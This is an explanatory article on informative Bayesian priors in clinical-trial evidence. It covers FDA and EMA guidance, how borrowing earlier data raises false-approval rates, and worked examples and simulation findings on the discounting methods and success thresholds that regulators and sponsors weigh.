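# Informative priors in regulatory evidence: false-approval rates, prespecification and simulated performance

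## What an informative prior is and why regulators are wary of it

A regulator normally judges a clinical trial of a new drug on that trial's data alone. The company that runs the trial, called the sponsor, compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Bayesian statistics lets the sponsor use earlier knowledge as well. A statistician expresses that knowledge as a probability distribution, called the prior, and combines it with the new data to get an updated distribution, called the posterior. An informative prior is built from outside evidence and is strong enough to affect the result. Using earlier data in this way is called borrowing.

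For years, regulators have occasionally allowed borrowing, mostly where patients are scarce. They remain wary because a prior can make a trial succeed that would have failed without it, and because the sponsor usually proposes the prior.

### Two ways to reach a verdict

Most drug trials use frequentist statistics, in which a probability describes how often something would happen if the same trial were repeated many times. The statistician assumes that the drug does nothing and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data. Before the trial, the sponsor sets a success criterion, the rule for which results count as positive, so that a useless drug would seldom meet it. The chance that a useless drug does meet it is the type I error rate, or false-approval rate. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) draft guidance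 *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), this rate is usually capped at 2.5%, one-sided, which means that only errors in the drug's favour count. Power is the chance that a drug with a real effect of a stated size meets the criterion, and sponsors conventionally aim for 80% or 90%.

In a Bayesian analysis, the sponsor has to show that the drug probably works, based on the posterior, which combines the prior with the data. FDA writes the rule as Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability the sponsor must exceed. FDA allows more than one way to choose a and c.

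A type I error rate of 2.5% means that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of producing a positive trial. This is easily confused with a posterior probability of 97.5% that a drug works, which means that, given the trial's results, there is a 2.5% chance the drug is useless. The type I error rate doesn't depend on anyone's prior beliefs, but it isn't enough to determine how many positive trials are wrong. If only one candidate drug in ten works and trials have 80% power, about 22% of positive results will come from useless drugs, even with a type I error rate of 2.5%. The posterior probability is what a doctor would want to know, but it is only as reliable as the prior.

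In a hypothetical trial, a sponsor gives a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, then measures improvement on a symptom scale. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of about 1.41 points. To hold the type I error rate at 2.5%, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 2.77 points. If the drug truly adds 4 points of improvement, the probability that the observed difference exceeds this threshold, called the trial's power, is 81%.

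Suppose the observed difference is 2.2 points, which fails the conventional significance test. A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior, which treats every effect size as equally plausible beforehand, gives a 94.0% probability that the drug helps. This also fails if the sponsor has to reach 97.5%. With a flat prior and this simple design, the two approaches always agree.

Suppose the sponsor adds an earlier trial of the same drug, with 50 patients in each group, in which the difference was 3 points. If each earlier patient counts as much as a new one, the prior has an effective sample size of 100, meaning it carries as much information as 100 patients. The combined estimate is the weighted average (200 × 2.2 + 100 × 3) / 300, or 2.47 points, with a standard error of 1.15. The probability of benefit rises to 98.4% and the trial succeeds. The sponsor could also discount the earlier trial by giving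 its patients half weight.

| Weight on the earlier trial | Effective sample size of the prior | Difference the new trial must exceed | Probability of benefit at 2.2 points | Verdict at 97.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2.77 points | 94.0% | Fails |
| Half | 50 | 2.35 points | 96.9% | Fails |
| Full | 100 | 1.89 points | 98.4% | Succeeds |

The new patients and their scores are the same in every row.

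Meeting the success criterion does not guarantee approval. FDA treats success criteria as "a point of discussion" with the sponsor about whether the results could contribute to substantial evidence of effectiveness, which the agency requires. FDA also considers safety and the results of other trials. *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), FDA's edition of a guideline written for Europe, Japan and the United States, requires a marketing application to bring together the evidence from all the reported trials. This gives some protection against a single trial that succeeded by chance. But if the new trial borrowed information from an old one, a reviewer who pools the two counts the old patients twice. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists multiple use of the same prior information as a topic for future guidance.

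### What worries regulators

The most direct worry is that more ineffective drugs will pass. In the example, full borrowing lowers the threshold for success from 2.77 points to 1.89, and a drug with no effect then passes about 9% of the time. FDA accepts that borrowing will typically raise the type I error rate. Power also rises, from 81% to 93% for a drug worth 4 points, but both increases result from the lower threshold. Annette Kopp-Schneider of the German Cancer Research Center made this point at a European Medicines Agency meeting in June 2025. The agency's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025) summarises her analysis that borrowing does not inherently increase power under strict frequentist evaluation. The example supports this, because raising the required probability until a drug with no effect again passes only 2.5% of the time returns the threshold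 to 2.77 points and the power to 81%.

Some statisticians reply that the type I error rate is the wrong thing to measure here. Andrew Gelman, Erik van Zwet and Witold Więcek argued this in a comment for the medical journal *JAMA*, reproduced in part in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (Gelman, 2026). They wrote that when there is substantial earlier evidence that a drug works, the assumption of no effect already conflicts with that evidence to some extent, so an error rate computed under that assumption means little. The argument is good if the earlier evidence is sound and applies to the new patients, but regulators often doubt exactly that. FDA gives the extreme case of a children's trial that borrows adult results at full weight. The adult data alone would already meet the usual success criteria, and would often outweigh the children's data whatever the children's results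 were.

Regulators also worry about analyses that sponsors choose after seeing the results. The FDA edition of E9 calls for every trial's protocol to set out the main features of the analysis before the trial begins. Borrowing adds choices about which earlier studies to use, how much weight to give them, and, in methods that cut the weight when old and new data disagree, how fast to cut it. Anyone who had seen the 2.2 points in the example would know that half weight fails and full weight succeeds. Fixing the prior before the new trial prevents the sponsor from choosing the weight this way, but the sponsor usually knows the earlier studies' results when it picks them, so it can still favor studies that help its case. FDA notes that it can help to settle the borrowing method before knowing the earlier trials' results, which is only possible if the sponsor plans that far ahead.

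Some Bayesians would allow a prior to be revised after it is set. Gelman and two co-authors stressed a prespecified data model in their *JAMA* comment, but they also wrote that both the prior and the data model deserve scrutiny when the data arrive, and that either may need to be revised. This is sensible scientific practice but awkward for a regulator, because a revision that corrects a bad assumption can look much the same on paper as one that rescues a failed trial.

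Another concern is who chooses the prior. Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd, also writing in *JAMA*, objected to a "loss of objectivity by incorporating sponsor- or investigator-specific priors". A reader of Gelman's blog called the problem a conflict of interest and said the regulator's staff should be able to tell the company which prior to use. Gelman answered that a company may choose the prior if it justifies the choice, since companies already choose the data model and the assumed effect size when planning a trial. He agreed that unlimited choice without vetting would be a conflict of interest.

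Priors and planning assumptions give sponsors opposite incentives. A sponsor that assumes too large an effect when it sets the number of patients ends up with a trial that is too small, which mostly hurts the sponsor. Assuming too large an effect in the prior makes success easier, which is a reason to check the prior more closely than the sample size. A prior's label is not much help in checking it, because the field has no standard definition of "weakly informative". The statistician Sander Greenland, who used to teach Bayesian methods and has since soured on them, said in Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* that he had reviewed studies whose "weakly informative" priors leaned heavily towards a specific outcome.

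### Why sponsors want to borrow all the same

For some patients, the realistic alternative to borrowing is a trial too small to be conclusive, or no trial. Children tend to be healthier than adults, so fewer can be enrolled in trials, and many drugs are approved only for adults. Doctors then prescribe them to children off-label. Borrowing from adult trials lets a smaller children's trial support a firmer conclusion, the Toronto statistician Anna Heath told Undark. Sponsors borrowed adult data in supportive analyses for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin. FDA's reviewers noted that type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children, but judged the underlying disease similar enough for the adult data to be relevant.

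Rare diseases raise the same difficulty. One sponsor proposed a placebo-controlled trial in epilepsy with myoclonic-atonic seizures that would borrow data from earlier trials of the same drug in other types of epilepsy. The best precedent among FDA's examples is Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut microbes that prevents repeat infections with the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The primary analysis of its large final trial formally included data from an earlier phase 2 trial and supported the product's approval in 2022.

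Borrowing can also reduce the number of patients given a placebo, because data from earlier control patients can replace part of the new control group. Marianne Lunzer, who chairs the group that coordinates clinical trials across the European Union, told the European Medicines Agency's workshop that newer methods, including Bayesian ones, could reduce patients' exposure to ineffective treatments. In the press release for FDA's draft, commissioner Marty Makary said Bayesian methods address "high costs and long timelines", which he counted among the biggest problems of drug development. Borrowing does so only when the earlier data are good. If they are not, the trial may be cheaper but lead to patients taking a useless drug.

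### The rules and where they stand

Regulators never banned Bayesian analyses. The 1998 E9 guideline came from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which European, Japanese and American regulators align their requirements. It deals mostly with frequentist methods, but the FDA edition permits Bayesian ones when "the reasons for their use are clear" and "the resulting conclusions are sufficiently robust". The guideline also allows the plausibility of a hypothesis to influence the choice of type I error rate. It does not explain how a sponsor would show that a conclusion is robust to its prior.

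FDA filled part of that gap in 2010 with guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices, but according to Undark it held off on doing so for drugs and biological products such as vaccines. In 2022 it promised the industry guidance on those too, as part of the periodic renewal of the law that has drug companies help fund FDA's reviews through fees. FDA announced the resulting draft in the Federal Register on 12 January 2026 and asked for comments by 13 March so that it could consider them before starting on the final version.

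The draft mainly covers trials in which a Bayesian analysis supports the primary conclusion about whether a drug is effective and safe. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) told sponsors that the draft does more than permit these methods, because they will have to justify their success criteria and priors and show in advance how the design performs. FDA's web page labels the document a draft that is not for implementation, and there is no sign yet of a final version. Even a final version would not be legally binding, since "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation and a sponsor may take another route that satisfies the statutes. Guidance does not bind FDA either, which is relevant to another of Greenland's complaints to Undark, that the agency has a record of making exceptions to its own guidelines.

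The European Medicines Agency is further behind. Its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), open for comment from 30 January to 30 April 2026, consists largely of questions. The agency concedes that its position on Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials, which are meant to prove that a drug works, is unclear. It asks how to deal with the lack of type I error control when a trial borrows prior information, and which other error measures might be acceptable. It plans to publish a draft reflection paper in September 2027 and a final one in June 2028.

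For now, a sponsor can satisfy one regulator and fail with another. Participants at a European Medicines Agency (EMA) workshop discussed a case in which FDA accepted a Bayesian result and EMA did not, apparently because they trusted the prior information to different degrees. The ICH has not resolved this difference. Its 2025 draft guideline on adaptive trials, in which the sponsor may change the design partway through according to preset rules, has a section on Bayesian methods. A footnote in slides from the EMA workshop describes that section as "not fully harmonized" and relies on the two conditions from 1998.

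## Working out how far borrowing raises the false-approval rate

In the two-group trial above, full borrowing raised the false-approval rate from 2.5% to about 9%. The increase depends on how optimistic the earlier data are and how many patients' worth of them the sponsor borrows relative to the size of the new trial. With a single group of patients, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

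### The 100-patient example

A sponsor gives a drug to 100 patients and measures each patient's change on a scale where individual results have a standard deviation of 1. A useless drug produces an average change of zero, and the sponsor hopes for 0.3. The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0.3 that carries as much information as n0 patients, so its variance is 1/n0. The trial succeeds if the posterior probability that the drug's average effect is above zero exceeds 97.5%.

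Write n for the number of new patients and m for their average result. The posterior is then a normal distribution with mean (n × m + 0.3 × n0) / (n + n0) and standard deviation 1/√(n + n0). More than 97.5% of a normal distribution lies above zero when its mean is more than 1.96 standard deviations above zero, so the trial succeeds when

(n × m + 0.3 × n0) / √(n + n0) > 1.96.

The new trial's z-score is its average divided by its standard error, which here is m × √n. Solving for the z-score gives the cutoff:

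z > (1.96 × √(n + n0) − 0.3 × n0) / √n.

With a prior worth 25 patients, the cutoff for z is (1.96 × √125 − 0.3 × 25) / 10 = 1.44. If the drug has no effect, z follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds this cutoff with probability 7.5%. If the true effect is 0.3, z has a mean of 3 and exceeds the cutoff with probability 94%.

| Patients the prior is worth | Probability of benefit from the prior alone | Cutoff on the new z-score | Average the new patients must exceed | Type I error rate | Power at a true effect of 0.3 |
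| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no prior | 1.96 | 0.196 | 2.5% | 85.1% |
| 25 | 93.3% | 1.44 | 0.144 | 7.5% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 98.3% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 18.4% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 99.9% | −0.23 | −0.023 | 59.0% | 99.9% |

A prior worth 43 patients or more puts the probability of benefit above 97.5% before anyone joins the new trial. The trial then succeeds unless the new patients' results bring the probability back below that threshold. With a prior worth 100 patients, the trial succeeds even if the new patients do slightly worse than expected on a drug with no effect.

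A larger new trial reduces the prior's influence, but slowly. With 400 new patients instead of 100, the prior worth 25 patients still produces a type I error rate of 5.0%, twice the usual limit.

Borrowing can raise or lower the false-approval rate, because the two terms in the formula have opposite effects on the cutoff. The optimism of the prior lowers the cutoff through 0.3 × n0, while the extra patients raise it through √(n + n0), because a prior also pulls a lucky result back towards the earlier average. If the prior worth 50 patients had a mean of zero, the cutoff would be 2.40 and the false-approval rate 0.8%. For a prior of that size, the two effects cancel at a mean of about 0.09, and any larger mean raises the false-approval rate.

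The same thing happened in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025), whose simulations included a trial of botox for leg spasticity in children. The adult results alone were only just convincing, with a 97.7% probability of benefit. With 39 children in each group and the adult data at half weight, the type I error rate was 7.5%. When the children's results were twice as variable, the rate fell to 2.4%, because the modest adult estimate now pulled high chance results down more than it helped them meet the threshold for success.

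### Why the extra power costs false approvals

In the second row of the table, borrowing raises power from 85% to 94% with no extra patients. A sponsor could reach the same decision in every trial by ignoring the earlier data and declaring success whenever z exceeds 1.44, which is the ordinary test run at a type I error rate of 7.5%.

Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, recommend routinely calculating the type I error rate of the analysis with borrowing, setting the ordinary test to the same rate, and comparing the power of the two. In the 100-patient example, the difference in power is zero in every row.

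As in the two-group trial, a stricter threshold restores the 2.5% error rate but removes the extra power. The required posterior probability would be 99.2% for the prior worth 25 patients, 99.8% for 50 and 99.98% for 100. The sponsor would need about 138 new patients to reach 94% power at a 2.5% error rate.

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that this holds for any method of borrowing in a wide class of trials. The proof is short:

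1. The earlier results are already on record when the new trial starts. Across hypothetical repetitions of the new trial, only the new data vary.
2. Any rule for success, however elaborate its use of the earlier results, therefore amounts to a list of new results that pass and new results that fail. That makes it a test on the new data alone.
3. In many common settings there is a uniformly most powerful test. No other test with the same limit on type I error has higher power, whatever the true effect.
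4. A borrowing rule that keeps to the limit is one of those other tests, or the same test. Its power can't be higher.

The likelihood ratio shows why the third step holds in the 100-patient example. A new z-score is exp(3z − 4.5) times as likely under a true effect of 0.3 as under no effect, and this ratio increases with z. A sponsor who may pass only 2.5% of useless drugs therefore gets the most power by passing the results with the highest z-scores, whatever the earlier study found. The same ratio explains why heavy borrowing adds more error than power. Going from no prior to one worth 25 patients adds 5.0 percentage points of error and 9.0 points of power. Going from 25 to 50 adds 10.9 points of error and 4.2 points of power, and going from 50 to 100 adds 40.6 points of error and 1.7 points of power.

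The theorem also applies to dynamic discounting, which reduces the weight of the earlier data when they disagree with the new data. Ideally, dynamic discounting would borrow when the drug works and stop when it doesn't. But the analyst can judge agreement only from the new data, so the discount is part of the rule in step 2. Kopp-Schneider and her co-authors concede that the result may feel counterintuitive for this reason.

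Kopp-Schneider and her co-authors use the example of a group of 40 children attached to an adult trial of a targeted cancer drug. A response rate of 20% would be of no interest, and the limit on type I error is 5%. Without borrowing, the children's trial succeeds if at least 13 children respond, which happens 4.3% of the time when the true rate is 20%. In the adult trial, 12 of 40 patients (30%) responded. They then borrowed the adult data in several ways while keeping the required posterior probability at 95%.

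| Analysis | Responders needed among 40 children | Type I error rate | Power if the true response rate is 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Adult data at a fixed half weight, or a hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Weight estimated from agreement, a half-and-half mixture prior, or pooling after a test for difference | 11 | 16.1% | 69% |

(For the mixture prior, the paper's text gives 12 responders, but its table of posterior probabilities has 95.7% at 11.) The adaptive methods in the last row raised the error rate more than the fixed half weight did, because 11 responders out of 40 is close enough to the adult result for these methods to borrow heavily. In each case, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues could bring the error rate back under 5% by making the threshold stricter, but doing so returned the requirement to 13 responders and removed the extra power.

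They also built a deliberately absurd method to show that borrowing can lose power. It uses the adult data, now 30 responders out of 100, only when the children's response rate matches the adult rate exactly. Once the threshold is high enough to control the error rate, the trial succeeds with exactly 12 responders or with 16 or more, but fails with 13, 14 or 15. The type I error rate is 4.7%, and power at a 30% response rate drops from 42% to 25%.

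### Where the theorem applies

The theorem applies only when a uniformly most powerful test exists, as it does for many of the simplest trial designs. These include one-sided questions about a single group whose outcome is binomial, Poisson, exponential, or normal with known variance, and one-sided comparisons of two normal means with the same known variance. For two-sided questions, and for comparing two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, there is often a test that is most powerful among unbiased tests, meaning those at least as likely to declare success when the drug works as when it doesn't. In those cases, borrowing must either raise the type I error rate or produce a biased test.

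The argument fails in basket trials, which test one drug in several patient groups at once. All the groups' results arrive during the trial, so none is fixed in advance, and there may be no single test that is best against every pattern of effects. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) acknowledges that sharing information between groups can add power in these trials, but warns that most borrowing methods do not control type I error by design. It suggests that a sponsor who needs strict control may do better with a standard procedure for multiple tests.

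Treating the earlier data as random would also make a gain in power possible, provided they come from the same distribution as the new data. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues point out that this amounts to analysing the two studies as one trial, a situation that seldom arises in practice.

The remaining option is to control the error rate only where the old and new data roughly agree. In *Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions*, her slides for the European workshop, Kopp-Schneider (2025) describes this as leaving the frequentist framework, since it requires trusting that the two sources are similar. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) shows that borrowing becomes useless if the error rate must stay at 2.5% for every possible disagreement between the sources. The paper also shows that power can rise if this limit only has to hold up to a stated amount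 of disagreement, but beyond that amount simple pooling can have a type I error rate as high as 100%.

Under the theorem, sponsors have to choose between strict error control and the benefits of borrowing. Kopp-Schneider and her co-authors would replace strict control with measures that account for how plausible each true effect is, rather than have sponsors stop borrowing. Their proposal raises the separate question of whether type I error is the right thing to limit.

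### How the discounting methods work

The common methods differ mainly in how they set the weight on the earlier data. Suppose the 0.3 in the 100-patient example came from an earlier study of 100 patients.

To form a power prior, the analyst raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1. This is called static discounting when the power is fixed. For a normal outcome, it is the same as counting each earlier patient as a fraction of a patient, so powers of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 give the last three rows of the first table.

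The analyst can make the discounting dynamic by setting the power according to how closely the studies agree. The "empirical Bayes" version, one of the adaptive methods in the children's example, uses the power that makes the new data most probable. Here, the earlier study counts in full if the two averages lie within 0.14 of each other. Its weight drops to 38% if the new patients average 0.11, and to 12.5% if they average zero. The type I error rate is 13%, compared with 59% for full borrowing. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, describe another version, the normalized power prior, in which the power has its own prior distribution and the analysis averages over its possible values.

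With a **commensurate prior**, the analyst assumes that the new effect differs from the old one by a random amount with some standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.1, its variance of 0.01 is added to the earlier study's sampling variance, also 0.01, so the prior has a variance of 0.02 and is worth 50 patients. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the prior is worth 20 patients and the type I error rate is 6.1%. For a single earlier study and a fixed standard deviation, this method is equivalent to a power prior. It becomes dynamic when the analyst gives the standard deviation its own prior. A large gap between the studies then makes a large standard deviation more probable, which weakens the borrowing.

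**Hierarchical models** treat the old and new effects as draws from a common distribution, whose spread controls the borrowing. With one earlier study, a between-trial standard deviation of 0.1 makes the prior worth about 33 patients. This is less than the commensurate prior's 50 because both effects can differ from the common mean. With many earlier trials, the analyst can estimate the spread from the variation in their results. With only two, Fauvel and colleagues note, the data can't determine the spread without a very strong prior, so the sponsor's assumption about it largely sets the weight.

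The amount of variation the model assumes between studies has a large effect on the error rate. In *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026), which covers trials with several planned looks at the data, the type I error rate was severely inflated when the model assumed no variation, but only slightly above the nominal 5% when it allowed some.

When the earlier evidence comes from several trials, analysts often use the hierarchical model in two stages. They first fit it to the earlier trials to predict the parameter in a new one, and then use that prediction, called the meta-analytic predictive prior, as the prior for the new trial (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026, *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*).

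To build a robust mixture prior, the analyst combines an informative prior with a vague one and gives each a starting weight. The new data then shift the weight towards whichever prior predicted them better.

In the 100-patient example, suppose half the weight is on the informative prior, worth 50 patients, and half is on a vague prior with mean 0 and variance 1, worth one patient. If the new patients average 0.138, that result is about 3.8 times as likely under the informative prior as under the vague one, so the informative prior's weight rises from 50% to 79%. The probability of benefit is 99.1% under the informative prior and 91.5% under the vague one, and the weighted average is 0.79 × 99.1% + 0.21 × 91.5% = 97.5%.

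The cutoff is therefore an average of 0.138, or a z-score of 1.38. The type I error rate is 8.3%, compared with 18.4% when the same informative prior has all the weight. Power at a true effect of 0.3 is 94.7%, the same as the ordinary test's at an 8.3% error rate.

Raising the vague prior's variance from 1 to 100 also increases the error rate, to 16%, because the prior then spreads its predictions so thinly that almost any plausible result favors the informative prior. Cutting the informative prior's starting weight from 50% to 9% brings the error rate back to about 8%. A reviewer therefore can't judge how much protection the mixture gives from the starting weights alone. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) studies this interaction and finds that mixtures with a very wide vague component can perform comparably to those with a narrower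 one, with less inflation of the type I error rate.

### Why dynamic discounting limits the rise but doesn't remove it

Static and dynamic discounting differ most clearly when the earlier average varies. The table compares type I error rates for the prior worth 50 patients, used alone and mixed half-and-half with the vague prior of variance 1.

| Mean of the informative prior | Used alone | Half-and-half mixture |
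| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| 0.3 | 18.4% | 8.3% |
| 0.4 | 34.4% | 7.0% |
| 0.6 | 72.6% | 3.2% |
| 1.0 | 99.5% | 2.4% |

When the informative prior is used alone, the false-approval rate rises as the prior exaggerates the effect more. In the mixture, the rate peaks at a prior mean of about 0.3, where the prior is moderately optimistic and hard to distinguish from the truth. The rate then falls, because a far too optimistic prior predicts the data so poorly that it loses nearly all its weight.

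Kopp-Schneider and colleagues found a similar contrast in a trial with 25 new patients and 20 earlier ones. They simulated 100 earlier studies of a drug with a true effect of 0.5 and calculated the type I error rate after borrowing from each. With a fixed half weight, the rate ranged from 0.7% to 41.9%, depending on chance variation in the earlier study's results. With the empirical Bayes weight, it ranged from 1.4% to 21.2%. As the earlier study's average increased further, the fixed-weight rate rose towards 100%, whereas the empirical Bayes rate peaked when that average was 0.56.

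Some inflation remains because a trial of this size is poor at detecting disagreement between the prior and the new data. If the drug has no effect and the informative prior has mean 0.3, the gap between the prior mean and the true effect is 0.3. The standard error of the observed gap, combining the uncertainty in the prior and in the new data, is 0.17, so the gap is only 1.7 standard errors and random variation will often hide it. Even if the new patients average exactly zero, the informative prior's weight in the mixture rises from 50% to 56%, because that result was even less likely under the vague prior.

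A useless drug can pass only if its patients happen to do well, which moves the new average closer to the earlier one. The two studies then appear to agree, so the method borrows more. At the cutoff of 0.138, the informative prior has 79% of the weight. Its weight drops to 8% when the new patients average about −0.2, so the discount is strongest for results that would fail with or without borrowing.

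Fauvel and colleagues measured how much methods still borrow from adult data when the drug works differently in children. In the botox trial with 117 children per group, the median robust mixture borrowed the equivalent of 134 adults per group when the drug worked as well in children as in adults, and still borrowed 74 when the drug did nothing in children. For most methods, borrowing made the estimate more accurate only when the true difference between adults and children was below about one and a half standard errors. A children's trial can hardly detect a difference of that size by itself.

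### What simulations found

Fauvel and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of these methods. They took six drugs that companies had tested in adults and in younger patients, fixed the adult results at their published values, and tried 56 combinations of method and setting for each trial design. They simulated 10,000 trials per scenario for four of the drugs and calculated the results exactly for the other two, which had yes-or-no outcomes. Every trial counted as a success if the posterior probability was above 97.5%.

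Full borrowing gave type I error rates between 77% and 100% for four of the six drugs. The adult estimates for these drugs were so precise and so far from zero that the analysis was positive almost regardless of the children's results. The table gives the ranges for several methods, along with the largest gain and loss in power compared with an ordinary test at the same type I error rate.

| Method | Type I error rate (median across designs, range across settings) | Largest power gain | Largest power loss |
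| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No borrowing | 2.5% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Commensurate prior | 2.8% to 20.5% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Robust mixture prior | 2.5% to 95.7% | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Normalized power prior | 10.0% to 36.1% | 1.0 point | 1.3 points |
| Empirical Bayes power prior | 20.1% | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Pooling after a test for difference | 3.9% to 38.4% | 4.6 points | 28.0 points |
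| Full borrowing | 95.7% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |

The ranges are wide because each method can be set to borrow cautiously or aggressively. For example, a robust mixture that gives the earlier data all the weight is the same as full borrowing, so a sponsor can't infer much about the error rate from the method's name.

Borrowing raised raw power a great deal in some cases. For aprepitant, a drug against vomiting after surgery, full borrowing with 47 children per group raised power from 11% to 60%. But almost all of these gains disappeared when the ordinary test was allowed the same error rate. Across all designs, the difference was less than one percentage point in 93.6% of comparisons. The worst losses came from pooling the data only if a test found no difference between the sources, a method that switches abruptly between full borrowing and none.

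The study's largest gain in power was 10.9 percentage points, in a version of the trial of belimumab, a lupus drug, with a lower response rate in the control group. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ordinary test was far from the best available. It had 57% power, while the most powerful test for someone who knew the control group's response rate had 85%. When the true control rate could differ from the assumed one by up to five percentage points, the borrowing method's error rate reached 5.5%. Allowing the ordinary test the same error rate reduced the gain to at most 1.7 points.

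The largest gain for mepolizumab, an asthma drug, held up better, falling only from 6.2 points to 5.0 under a similar check. This is also consistent with the theorem, because the standard test for that kind of outcome isn't the most powerful one. Sponsors with such outcomes may therefore be able to gain a few points of power without extra error, but they would have to demonstrate this for their own design.

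In other simulations, borrowing produced larger gains with the error rate under control. Long, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian predictive framework for adaptive interim-analysis timing with robust borrowing*, simulated large cancer trials that borrowed from a smaller, earlier trial of the same drug, with a 2.5% limit on type I error. Full borrowing raised the error rate substantially when the earlier trial was too favorable, and more so when that trial was larger. A standard commensurate prior reduced the inflation but still exceeded the limit in several scenarios. A version tuned in advance kept the error rate close to that of the trial without borrowing and had more power.

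The extra power most likely comes from the prior for the control group, which was very informative and which the simulation always centred on the true value for the new trial. A sponsor who knew the control group's true outcome that well could run a more powerful trial without any data from earlier patients on the drug. Long and colleagues also tuned the error rate at a chosen limit on the disagreement between the two trials, so their method doesn't provide strict control in the theorem's sense.

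Some methods set an explicit limit on inflation of the type I error rate. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (2025) combines dynamic borrowing with direct control of this rate, so a sponsor and regulator could agree on the limit beforehand. Fauvel and colleagues included an older method of this type in their comparison, with a target of 6.5%, and found that its error rate ranged from 4.6% to 7.7%. In the smallest aprepitant trial, it had up to 22 percentage points less power than an ordinary test with the same error rate.

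## Choosing the success criterion and the error rates to report

A sponsor that borrows earlier data can keep the usual 97.5% threshold and accept more false approvals, or raise the threshold and usually lose the power gained by borrowing. FDA's 2026 draft describes three ways to choose the threshold. They can lead to different decisions on the same data, so the sponsor and the agency need to agree on one before the trial starts.

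### Three ways to set the threshold

The most conservative way to set the threshold is to calibrate it to a type I error rate. In the rule Pr(d > a) > c, the sponsor sets a to zero and raises c until a useless drug passes only 2.5% of the time. In the 100-patient example with a prior worth 50 patients, this requires the new trial's z-score to exceed 1.96, or an average result above 0.196. At that cutoff, the posterior mean is (100 × 0.196 + 50 × 0.3) / √150 = 2.83 posterior standard deviations above zero. The posterior probability is then 99.8%, which becomes the new value of c. Power falls from 98% back to 85%.

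Calibration protects patients even when the prior is wrong. FDA suggests it for trials that use Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive design, or whose priors carry little information, and it has little downside in those trials. Glo-BNHL is one such trial, testing new drugs for a childhood lymphoma that affects about 30 eligible patients a year worldwide. According to the European Medicines Agency's workshop report, a drug advances if the posterior probability exceeds 80% after 15 patients and 95% after 30. The investigators used minimally informative priors and confirmed that the design controlled type I error.

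Alternatively, the sponsor and FDA can interpret the posterior probability directly as the chance that the drug is effective, and decide whether the remaining chance that it is ineffective is small enough for the disease in question. FDA considers this appropriate for trials that borrow external data, provided that the prior reflects those data accurately and completely. The advantage of this approach is that the decision uses all the evidence.

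However, a confident prior can meet the criterion by itself, as the prior worth 50 patients does at 98.3%. For belimumab, a prior that gives the adult results full weight puts the probability of benefit in children above 99.9%. Best, Ajimi and colleagues (2024) remark in *Beyond the Classical Type I Error* that anyone who thought this prior justified might see no need for a children's trial. Direct reading therefore makes sense only with a prior that leaves real doubt about the drug's benefit.

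The FDA's remaining option is to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. If a false approval is 39 times as harmful as a missed drug, the regulator minimises expected harm by approving whenever the posterior probability that the drug works exceeds 97.5% (odds of 39 to 1). For a fatal disease with no treatment, a regulator might accept a ratio of 9 to 1 and a threshold of 90%. A calibrated threshold of 99.8% looks severe to someone who believes the prior, because it treats a false approval as about 420 times as harmful as a missed drug.

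When the threshold is set by weighing losses, both sides have to state a trade-off that a fixed 2.5% error rate leaves unstated. But a lenient threshold adds to the risk of false approval that an optimistic prior creates. With a prior worth 50 patients and a threshold of 90%, the cutoff on the new z-score drops to 0.07, and a useless drug passes 47% of the time.

The simplest version of this approach raises a instead of lowering c, so that the benefit has to be large enough to outweigh the drug's risks. If the sponsor must show a 97.5% probability that the effect exceeds 0.1, with the same prior, the cutoff becomes 2.40 and a drug with no effect passes 0.8% of the time. A drug with an effect of exactly 0.1, which is not quite enough, passes 8% of the time, and power at an effect of 0.3 is 73%. In such a trial, the error rate at an effect of 0.1 matters more than the error rate at no effect.

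### Whether type I error is the right thing to limit

European assessors tend to start from the position that each trial should stand by itself. Peter van de Ven, who assesses trial methods for the Dutch regulator, gives his own views in *EU Concept Paper on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025). He lists self-standing evidence as the standard basis for approval and describes rejecting the hypothesis of no effect as a severe test. This position is strong because a limit on type I error protects the public whether or not the sponsor is right about the earlier data. The limit also gives regulators one standard for products whose sponsors hold very different prior beliefs.

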